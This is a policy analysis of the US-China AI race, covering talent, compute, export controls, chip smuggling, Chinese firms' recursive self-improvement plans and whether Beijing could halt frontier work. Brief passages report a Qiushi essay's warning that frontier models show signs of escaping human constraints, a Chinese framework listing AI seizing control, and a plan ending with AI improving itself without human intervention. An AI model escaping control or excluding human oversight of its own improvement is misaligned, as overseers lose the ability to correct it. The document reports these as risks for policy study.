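The security company Recorded Future judged in 2025 that the United States still had an advantage in AI talent, thanks to immigration and its elite universities. It also thought that the immigration advantage was declining and that the lead in talent mattered less and less in practice. Each researcher who leaves an American company for a Chinese one both weakens the American side and strengthens the Chinese one. This can happen within months, while training a new generation of researchers takes many years.

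Chinese organisations file about 70% of the world's AI patents, but patents are poor evidence of the ability to train a frontier model. China's models are better evidence. Chinese companies share about a ninth of the world's AI compute, yet they have stayed within five months of the frontier. They could hardly have done that if they were short of capable researchers, even allowing for what they copied. Over fifteen years, a larger supply of engineers could become a considerable advantage for China. It would count for less if AI systems took over most of the research, since chips would then matter more than people.

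Data gives China less of an advantage than its population suggests. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and ByteDance can use their conversations to find where its models fail. But American companies also have enormous numbers of users, and developers in both countries can collect text from the public internet. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in March 2026, but a developer learns little from people who run its model on their own computers. There is little sign that a lack of data is holding back either country's best developers.

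### Factories and adoption

China has a huge advantage in manufacturing. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, compared with almost 38,500 in the United States, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. This partly reflects how many factory workers China has. For the same number of employees, IFR counts 166 robots in China, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. The United States also ranks ahead of China on this measure.

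This advantage has little effect on the frontier today because robots do not train language models. It could matter later, when companies use AI to run machines and those machines supply data about the physical world. IFR's *China Makes "AI-Powered Robots" Core of National Strategy* forecasts that wide use of AI in ordinary industrial robots will take five to ten years, and that general-purpose humanoid robots will take longer. Investors are already funding the field. Chinese start-ups working on robots and similar machines raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, and more than 150 manufacturers have entered the humanoid market.

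The two countries' companies have adopted AI at a similar rate. In a McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 88% of organisations in Greater China (which includes Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau) said they used AI in at least one part of their work in 2025, up from 48% in 2023. The North American figure rose from 61% to 90%. The survey counts an organisation that only uses a chatbot in its marketing department the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, so it cannot show which region's organisations use AI more deeply.

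Price wars have helped adoption in China. By mid-2023 the country had at least 130 large language models, many nearly identical, and Wang reports that competition cut the price of using them by more than 90%. Baidu's chief executive called this competition a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power. It was wasteful for a country short of chips, but it also made cheap AI available to many businesses.

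Governments can speed up adoption by buying AI themselves. Stanford HAI found that American public bodies spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, though some of that money paid for research. China promotes adoption through its AI+ Initiative.

Recorded Future thinks the spread of AI, more than its invention, will very likely decide which country gains most from it economically and geopolitically. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly describes the rivalry as a test of whole economic and political systems. This may well be right about wealth and influence, but a country could lead in adoption for years without building the most advanced AI, which is where restraint would mostly apply.

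### Scale against the scarcest input

AI companies can partly substitute one input for another, unlike a carmaker with a thousand engines, who can build at most a thousand cars however many tyres they have. China's extra electricity can therefore be useful even before it gets more chips. Cheap power makes it affordable to run less efficient chips, good engineers get more out of each chip, and companies with money can rent chips in another country.

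A recent test of how far substitution goes came in November 2026, when the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Within weeks, Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. China still had its power plants, engineers and customers. Moonshot has an interest in complaining about the rules, and a few weeks is a short test, but this is fairly strong evidence that chips are now the bottleneck.

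Most of the advantages of China's size would hardly matter in a contest that ends within two years. New universities and robot factories would come too late to help. China could finish many more data centres in that time, but would struggle to get enough chips to fill them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

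Fifteen years is long enough for a country to build an industry it lacks, as China has shown with electric cars. About 500 electric-vehicle companies appeared there between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after the government began to withdraw subsidies. The survivors had learned to build cars very cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Anyone who expects the same in AI can point out that this happened despite the waste in China's system.

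Chips have not followed that pattern so far. China's main state fund for the chip industry has raised about $98 billion in three rounds since 2014, yet Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. State money is also not always patient. Wang found that funds with a nominal horizon of 15 to 20 years often face pressure for results in three to five, because local officials change posts that often and private investors demand their money back. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* quotes the opposing argument, that China's policy banks and guidance funds can provide the "patient capital" AI requires.

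China would also take a long time to match American investment in AI. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI investment to grow by 39% in 2027. If it kept growing at that rate and American investment grew by 20% a year, China would catch up in about twelve years. If American investment grew by only 10% a year, it would take between seven and eight years.

The growth of American AI companies' compute could well slow. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years, they may have so much of the total that their compute can grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building these faster would require dramatic economic changes. Cheap power and fast construction would then matter much more than they do today.

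A few months of American caution would therefore give China little chance to use its size. A unilateral pause of ten years would give it time to build the chip industry it lacks, and might turn its other advantages into a lead. This would change if recursive self-improvement made an early lead permanent. China's size would then help too late to matter, but even a short American delay could permanently lose the lead if it were small.

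## Is China's leadership racing, and could it stop?

China could use a long Western pause to overtake the United States, but only if someone there wanted to and nobody stopped them. The Chinese government could aim to spread useful AI through the economy while Chinese companies aim at superintelligence, and the government may or may not be able to stop them. Politicians who say that "China" is racing usually treat the government and the companies as one. The United States can bargain with the government if it doesn't want superintelligence and can control its companies, but a government that can't control them has little to offer in a deal, even if its leaders are sincere.

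### What Beijing's plans ask for

The State Council's August 2025 plan for the AI+ Initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for the adoption rate of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials could meet these targets with models that stay several months behind the frontier, although the plan also supports research into new model designs and more efficient training.

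In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. Sheehan says Americans interpret each new result as a sign of how close AGI is, while China's leaders do not start from the conclusion that it is close. But he also calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about". The introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese political economist Di, also describes a leadership that prefers practical uses, but says Xi's belief in AI as a cure for the country's problems is "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence. That belief would fit the long history, traced in *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026), of treating science as a main engine of development and state-building. Leaders with that much faith in a technology have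 a reason to keep improving it, whatever they think of superintelligence.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the government released in Shanghai in July 2025, calls on other countries to build more computing infrastructure and share open-source technology, and it supports better access to AI for developing countries. It also calls for risk testing, emergency plans and shared information about threats, but it proposes no limit on how capable models may become.

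The government may now be moving towards firmer rules. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover training as well as finished products. However, the State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the 2025 plan, so the announcement does not guarantee firmer rules.

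None of these documents describes a race to superintelligence. Beijing would not announce a secret programme in them, but they do guide what ministries and provincial officials spend their time and money on. Rhodium Group's finding that state investment goes mainly to chips instead of frontier developers is also evidence against such a race. The better-supported view is that Beijing wants strong AI and wants China to be able to make it independently, but has not committed itself to reaching superintelligence first.

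### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on how to meet the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Most of it covers the gap between rich and developing countries, the weaknesses of global governance and possible remedies. One paragraph lists familiar risks such as faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on power grids and mistakes by military software. In the same paragraph, 青原 writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival.

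An intelligence explosion usually means runaway recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase in the essay more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The difference may not matter much, because the essay also says that advanced agents show signs of continuing to evolve by themselves.

The essay could be a policy signal or the journal's own view. Sheehan called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay also bases its recommendations on a speech Xi gave in July. Eleven days after the essay appeared, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning word for word. The warning is therefore very unlikely to have been an editor's mistake, but the repetition is not further evidence of what China's leaders think.

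However, the essay appeared under the name 青原, not that of a leader or ministry, and its survival warning is one sentence in a long text. The idea was also not new to Chinese officials. A national standards committee published a safety framework in September 2024 that listed the risk of AI trying to seize control from humans, and in the two years since, Beijing has not limited how capable models may become.

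On either reading, the essay is not a call to slow down. The author wants safety "red lines" and AI that always stays under human control, but also room for industry to experiment, and blames "individual countries" for export controls that damage trust. Because great powers distrust each other, the essay recommends cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion within a year or two would be unlikely to start there. The essay is probably a sign that Party writers are now allowed to discuss loss of control openly, and foreign negotiators can quote it, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its own companies.

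### What the companies say they want

Chinese companies talk much more openly than the government about building AI that improves itself. In a meeting with investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described AI progress as a series of steps: models that reason through a problem in writing in 2025, agents in 2026, then models that keep learning, then models that can develop their own successors, and finally robots. The reporters 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, confirmed the transcript with a firm that had invested in DeepSeek, though DeepSeek did not reply to them. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026), another collection of Liang's remarks, includes his hope that the next model will help with DeepSeek's own development, which he considers the fastest way to reach AGI.

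Liang also told the investors that "restraint" was DeepSeek's core strategy, a word that Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, found unusual for a technology founder. He meant forgoing quick profits and side projects such as video generation to improve the company's chances of building AGI. In this debate, the word means nearly the opposite, holding back from developing advanced AI.

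Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has put the most money behind the idea. In September 2026 it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it would raise about HK$39.3 billion after costs. About 60% of that, or US$3 billion, would go to its next GLM model, a system it calls "fully self-training", and the computing infrastructure for both. According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, the company plans for each generation of models to generate and filter training data for the next, build the practice tasks, and improve the software that trains and runs it.

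Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, announced that in two weeks a GLM model had tripled the amount of work the company's serving system could handle. "We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," Tang wrote, as translated from AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Humans still set the goals, design the feedback and review every high-risk change. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang regards self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and has warned that it could create new risks for human oversight.

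Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. His team tried a version of it on a small model from Alibaba. The model attempted command-line tasks and kept only the attempts that passed every check. It wrote a manual from each success, and a second agent looked for leaked answers. The model then had to repeat the task from the manual in a fresh environment. The process raised its score on a demanding test from 0% to 19.84%, about level with some smaller American models. 字母榜's *用阿里当基座，腾讯混元实现了“小RSI”* (2026) points out that the team tried this on only one small model, so nobody yet knows whether it would work on a large one. 董's *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* (2026) reports that Yao's team said in November that Tencent plans a much larger model next.

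Moonshot AI says its goal is AGI and global expansion, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson. Alibaba has publicly embraced superintelligence as well as AGI, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI models, told a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that policymakers and investors packed the room. In September, Chinese researchers from leading universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report that sets out a five-stage plan, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). In the fifth stage, AI would govern its own improvement without human intervention.

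These plans don't show that every company expects AI far beyond human ability. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reports that Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, called superintelligence a vague idea and expected AI to surpass people only in some respects by 2030. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come slowly, through robots and experience of the physical world. Liang's staircase doesn't fit that description, since it puts self-improvement before robots.

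Companies that are raising money also have a reason to sound ambitious, and Z.ai's and Tencent's demonstrations are narrow. Still, Z.ai has told a stock exchange how it will spend billions, which is a more serious commitment than a remark at a conference. The claim that Chinese companies only care about practical applications is no longer reasonable.

It is less certain whether Chinese developers would keep going if American companies stopped. Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier for taking their AGI ambitions so seriously, says they see themselves as fast followers who expect to use American companies' solutions to the hard problems of alignment (making AI do what people intend) and security. If American companies paused all their work, including safety research, Chinese developers would have to solve these problems themselves or go without solutions.

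### Could the state stop them?

China's government can hold an industry back using the same power over companies, money and local officials that leads some people to expect an authoritarian state to race faster. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, the most in history. Over the following year, the government fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion and ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi. It also banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months.

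No Chinese AI company is obviously more powerful than Ant was. But in Ant's case the government was worried about financial risk, data and the political independence of big companies, and it could address those concerns without giving up a strategic technology. It also later reversed course. By 2023 officials were courting technology companies again, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders. A halt to frontier AI would have to survive similar pressure to reverse, with much more at stake.

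The state already controls which chatbots reach the public. Since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Baidu got approval and opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone at the end of that month. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. But the rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover a model that a company used only to build its successor, where the danger of recursive self-improvement would be greatest. Beijing would need a new rule to stop a company from using a model this way, perhaps one of the life-cycle standards it has promised.

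*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the Chinese system as "managed pluralism". The phrase fits a state that lets many companies compete within limits it can change at short notice. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The companies wanted the chips, so the order is direct evidence that Beijing can make AI developers act against their immediate interests.

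People whom the government is not watching are harder to stop. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, which government guidelines had forbidden since 2003. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, and the legislature later made such experiments a crime. The response was severe, but it came after the children had been born. He had worked at a public university, and the authorities either did not know about the work or did not stop it.

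The closest precedent for a ban on AI training is probably China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, because mining also takes large buildings full of specialised chips. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, then rose back to 22% by September. Some miners had probably kept operating and hidden their location for a while by routing their traffic through other countries.

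Local officials sometimes helped cryptocurrency miners hide. From 2017 to 2021, Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, gave subsidies and electricity to a company that ran more than 160,000 mining machines. The company at one stage used about a tenth of the city's power, and Xiao had departments falsify their statistics to conceal this. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for abuse of power and bribery.

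A frontier AI project would be easier to find than a Bitcoin mine. Perhaps a dozen Chinese companies could attempt one, and they need scarce advanced chips that the state helps to allocate. Beijing could probably halt their largest training runs within weeks. It would have more trouble stopping smaller projects, especially now that local governments have rushed to spend money on data centres. It also could not recall the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already published.

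Central power therefore lets a few leaders change course quickly in either direction, so it does not necessarily mean faster racing. Their decision to stop would be harder to block than a similar decision in Washington, where companies could go to court and Congress could object. But the same leaders could also reverse it without anyone else's approval.

### Secrecy

The powers that would let Beijing enforce a halt would also help it hide a breach. The government could publicly order companies to stop while secretly letting a few of them, or the army, continue. Employees would find it dangerous to reveal this. In the United States, Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic had 170 million views by the time Smith (2026) wrote *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, and he was soon giving television interviews. A Chinese researcher could not count on the same freedom to accuse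 an employer, let alone the state.

For now, outsiders learn a great deal from Chinese companies because those companies want customers and investors. Tang has described running a model on more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators (AI chips), and Z.ai's stock exchange filing gives a spending plan to June 2028. Foreign institutes can also test Chinese models themselves when the model weights are published. Much of this information would disappear if the state took over frontier development, which a country that is cheating has a strong reason to do.

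Even if Beijing were honest, Chinese companies and provinces could also hide their work from it, as Xiao hid a large computing operation from his own government for years. If American officials caught a Chinese company breaking an agreement, they could not be sure whether Chinese leaders had ordered the violation, tolerated it or not known about it. To trust a Chinese promise, they would need evidence that Beijing was keeping its word and that it knew what its companies and provinces were doing.

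### How Beijing might read a Western slowdown

If American companies slowed down, Chinese leaders might take it as reassurance, weakness or a trick. The first public reactions leaned towards suspecting a trick. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the debate by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Party's main newspaper, then published Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in which Chinese experts said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China.

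The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies wanted to stop their competitors from narrowing the gap, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Both thought the Americans were worried, and Qi cited Stanford's finding that the performance gap was only 2.7% to support this view. If China's leaders agree, they may see a slowdown as a sign that China should push harder. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, also complained of American zero-sum thinking, but said that major economies needed to coordinate because no country could handle AI alone.

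Global Times chose these experts, and none of them specialises in AI safety. Other Chinese writers take the danger more seriously. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian presents AI safety as an area where cooperation between China and the U.S. still matters. China Daily has interviewed an expert who worries that superintelligence could be "super-malevolent" and would be hard to control because people could not understand it. Macau Post Daily reprinted the interview as *Superintelligence development*, with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own.

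The suspicion has some basis beyond propaganda, because Amodei asked for tighter chip controls along with the slowdown. Chinese scholars see this as part of a longer pattern. According to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong, a scholar at the university, told a Chinese news site that the last three American administrations all assumed China was their most important rival in AI.

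But these people were reacting to a proposal. Ma's prediction has already proved slightly wrong, since Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is a small sacrifice for a company in the lead and might not impress Ma. A longer delay that cost several American companies money, and that outsiders could confirm, would be harder to dismiss as a trick. But if Washington tightened chip controls at the same time, Beijing would probably still call it containment.

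Reassurance would also depend on what Chinese leaders fear. An American slowdown gives them a chance to catch up if they mainly fear the United States, but a reason to slow down too if they also fear losing control of AI. Smith therefore argues that people who want a slowdown must make China "properly scared" of the technology. The Qiushi essay suggests that some people in the Party already are, but it never mentions the Chinese companies trying to build self-improving AI.

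## How much have chip export controls held China back?

Chinese AI companies have engineers, electricity and customers but too few advanced chips, a shortage the United States has tried to maintain since 2022 through export controls. The controls might give the West more time for restraint if they are what holds China back, but they could shorten that time if they mainly drive China to build its own chips and distrust American offers. Chinese companies almost certainly have much less compute than they would have bought without the controls. It is much harder to say how many months of progress they have lost as a result.

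### How a few countries can withhold a chip

An American company such as Nvidia designs the logic die, the piece of silicon that does an AI chip's calculations. TSMC, in Taiwan, then prints the design onto silicon wafers. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it to the logic die. HBM is a stack of memory dies, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the logic and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires.

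Chip factories depend on lithography machines, which use light to draw the pattern of transistors. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it (Chhabra's 2025 Senate subcommittee testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Japanese companies make many of the other machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

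The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea because its export rules also cover foreign products made with American technology, which every advanced chip factory uses. The Netherlands and Japan require licenses for their own exports of chipmaking machines. Controls on finished chips limit the compute China can buy now, while controls on memory and machines take years to have their full effect because they limit what China can make later.

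### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower links. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that Anthropic had noticed quite early that developers could train models in ways that got around the slower links.

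The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the computing power of its H200 but very fast memory, making it poor for training models but good for running them. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but by then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it.

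In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped how many most countries could import. Data-centre operators could have got exemptions if they tracked their chips and reported on them regularly (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply.

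The American government stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April. It let them resume in July, but Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

The H200 followed a similar course. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale, and in January Commerce began considering applications case by case. Applicants must certify that the exports will not reduce the supply of chips for American customers. The chips also pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but this time Beijing held up the imports. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but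 shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of US-approved AI chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The US may still license H200 sales, but for now neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government is letting many through. The US still bans sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, though Trump has suggested that the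 company could sell them there in two or three years.

Until recently, American law controlled the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese company could legally use banned chips as long as they stayed in, say, Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Data centres abroad and companies that export chips must now investigate their customers, including who owns them. Sellers also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with sales in progress have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get the licences.

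### How much compute China has

Analysts usually convert chips into H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one and an H20 as about 0.15. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China gets a total of 2.8 million H100e through four channels.

There are newer estimates for three of the channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling than ChinaTalk does. Epoch AI has also estimated how many chips Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make in 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate of how much compute Chinese companies can rent abroad.

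| Channel | ChinaTalk, April 2026 (H100e) | Range | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | plus some H200s since August |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 660,000 by the end of 2025 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | plus 880,000 from Huawei in 2026 |
| Rented overseas | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | about 1 million by the end of 2026 (680,000–1.46 million) |
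| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | about 4 million by the end of 2026 |

The 4 million is a rough sum of the newer figures. It leaves out chips smuggled in 2026, for which there is no good estimate, and does not subtract chips that have worn out. It may also count some of Huawei's output from early 2026 twice. The true figure could easily be 3 million or 6 million.

China's share of the world's compute is probably falling even as its total grows. The 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated for China were about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold by then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026. That would bring the world total to more than 40 million by the end of the year, and China would have access to less than a tenth of that.

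A companion article from ChinaTalk worked instead from how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors worked separately until they had finished. Their agreement is reassuring, but it could be luck, since the second author admits to relying on even more guesswork than the first.

Converting chips into H100e also hides differences in how well they work. The H20 gets a low score but may be better than an H100 at running models. Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice than their score suggests, because their software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

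The largest channel, remote access to chips abroad, is also the most uncertain. All four big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves customers based in China. The chips' distance from China should matter little for training, because a company can run a whole job inside one foreign data centre. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. The Institute for Progress projected that remote access would nearly triple to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, as much as ChinaTalk found in all four channels together. If the November rule works, its largest effect will be preventing that growth.

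### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It first added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It discounted this total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. This gave about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers inside China, where trading in the banned chips is legal, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got about 700,000. The range is so wide mainly because the share of smuggling that becomes public could be from 10% to 80%.

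Customs records offer some independent support. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. They specifically allege in the indictment that servers worth $510 million arrived there in the spring of 2025. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations.

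The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips left its territory.

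Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). When the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that dealers had sold over $1 billion of restricted chips in China in three months, Nvidia insisted there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

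Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denied that the company had broken the rules and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Senators also questioned Huang about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that suspicion. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

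Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told the company about Megaspeed. The testimony makes it very hard to keep denying large-scale smuggling, but it includes no new figure for how many chips got through.

The Commerce Department is also under scrutiny. Bessent said it was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, a wish for better relations with Beijing weakened enforcement of controls that both parties in Congress support.

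### Can China make its own chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, a quarter of the number that Nvidia sells. But Huawei's best chip does 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The average Nvidia chip now delivers about seven times as much compute as the average Huawei chip, so Huawei's chips provide less than 4% as much compute in total as Nvidia's.

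Memory is the main bottleneck, and Huawei still depends on foreign suppliers for much of it. About a third of its 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), half use slower ordinary memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile will probably run out this year. Huawei has also relied on foreign factories for logic dies. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

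Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips with its fastest network, and Huawei plans to link up to 8,192. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said there is "no need to worry" about American restrictions because clusters of Huawei chips can match the best foreign products, TechCentral reported. The extra chips help less than they might, because distant chips in Huawei's largest system have to share parts of the network and can slow each other down. In Nvidia's system, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

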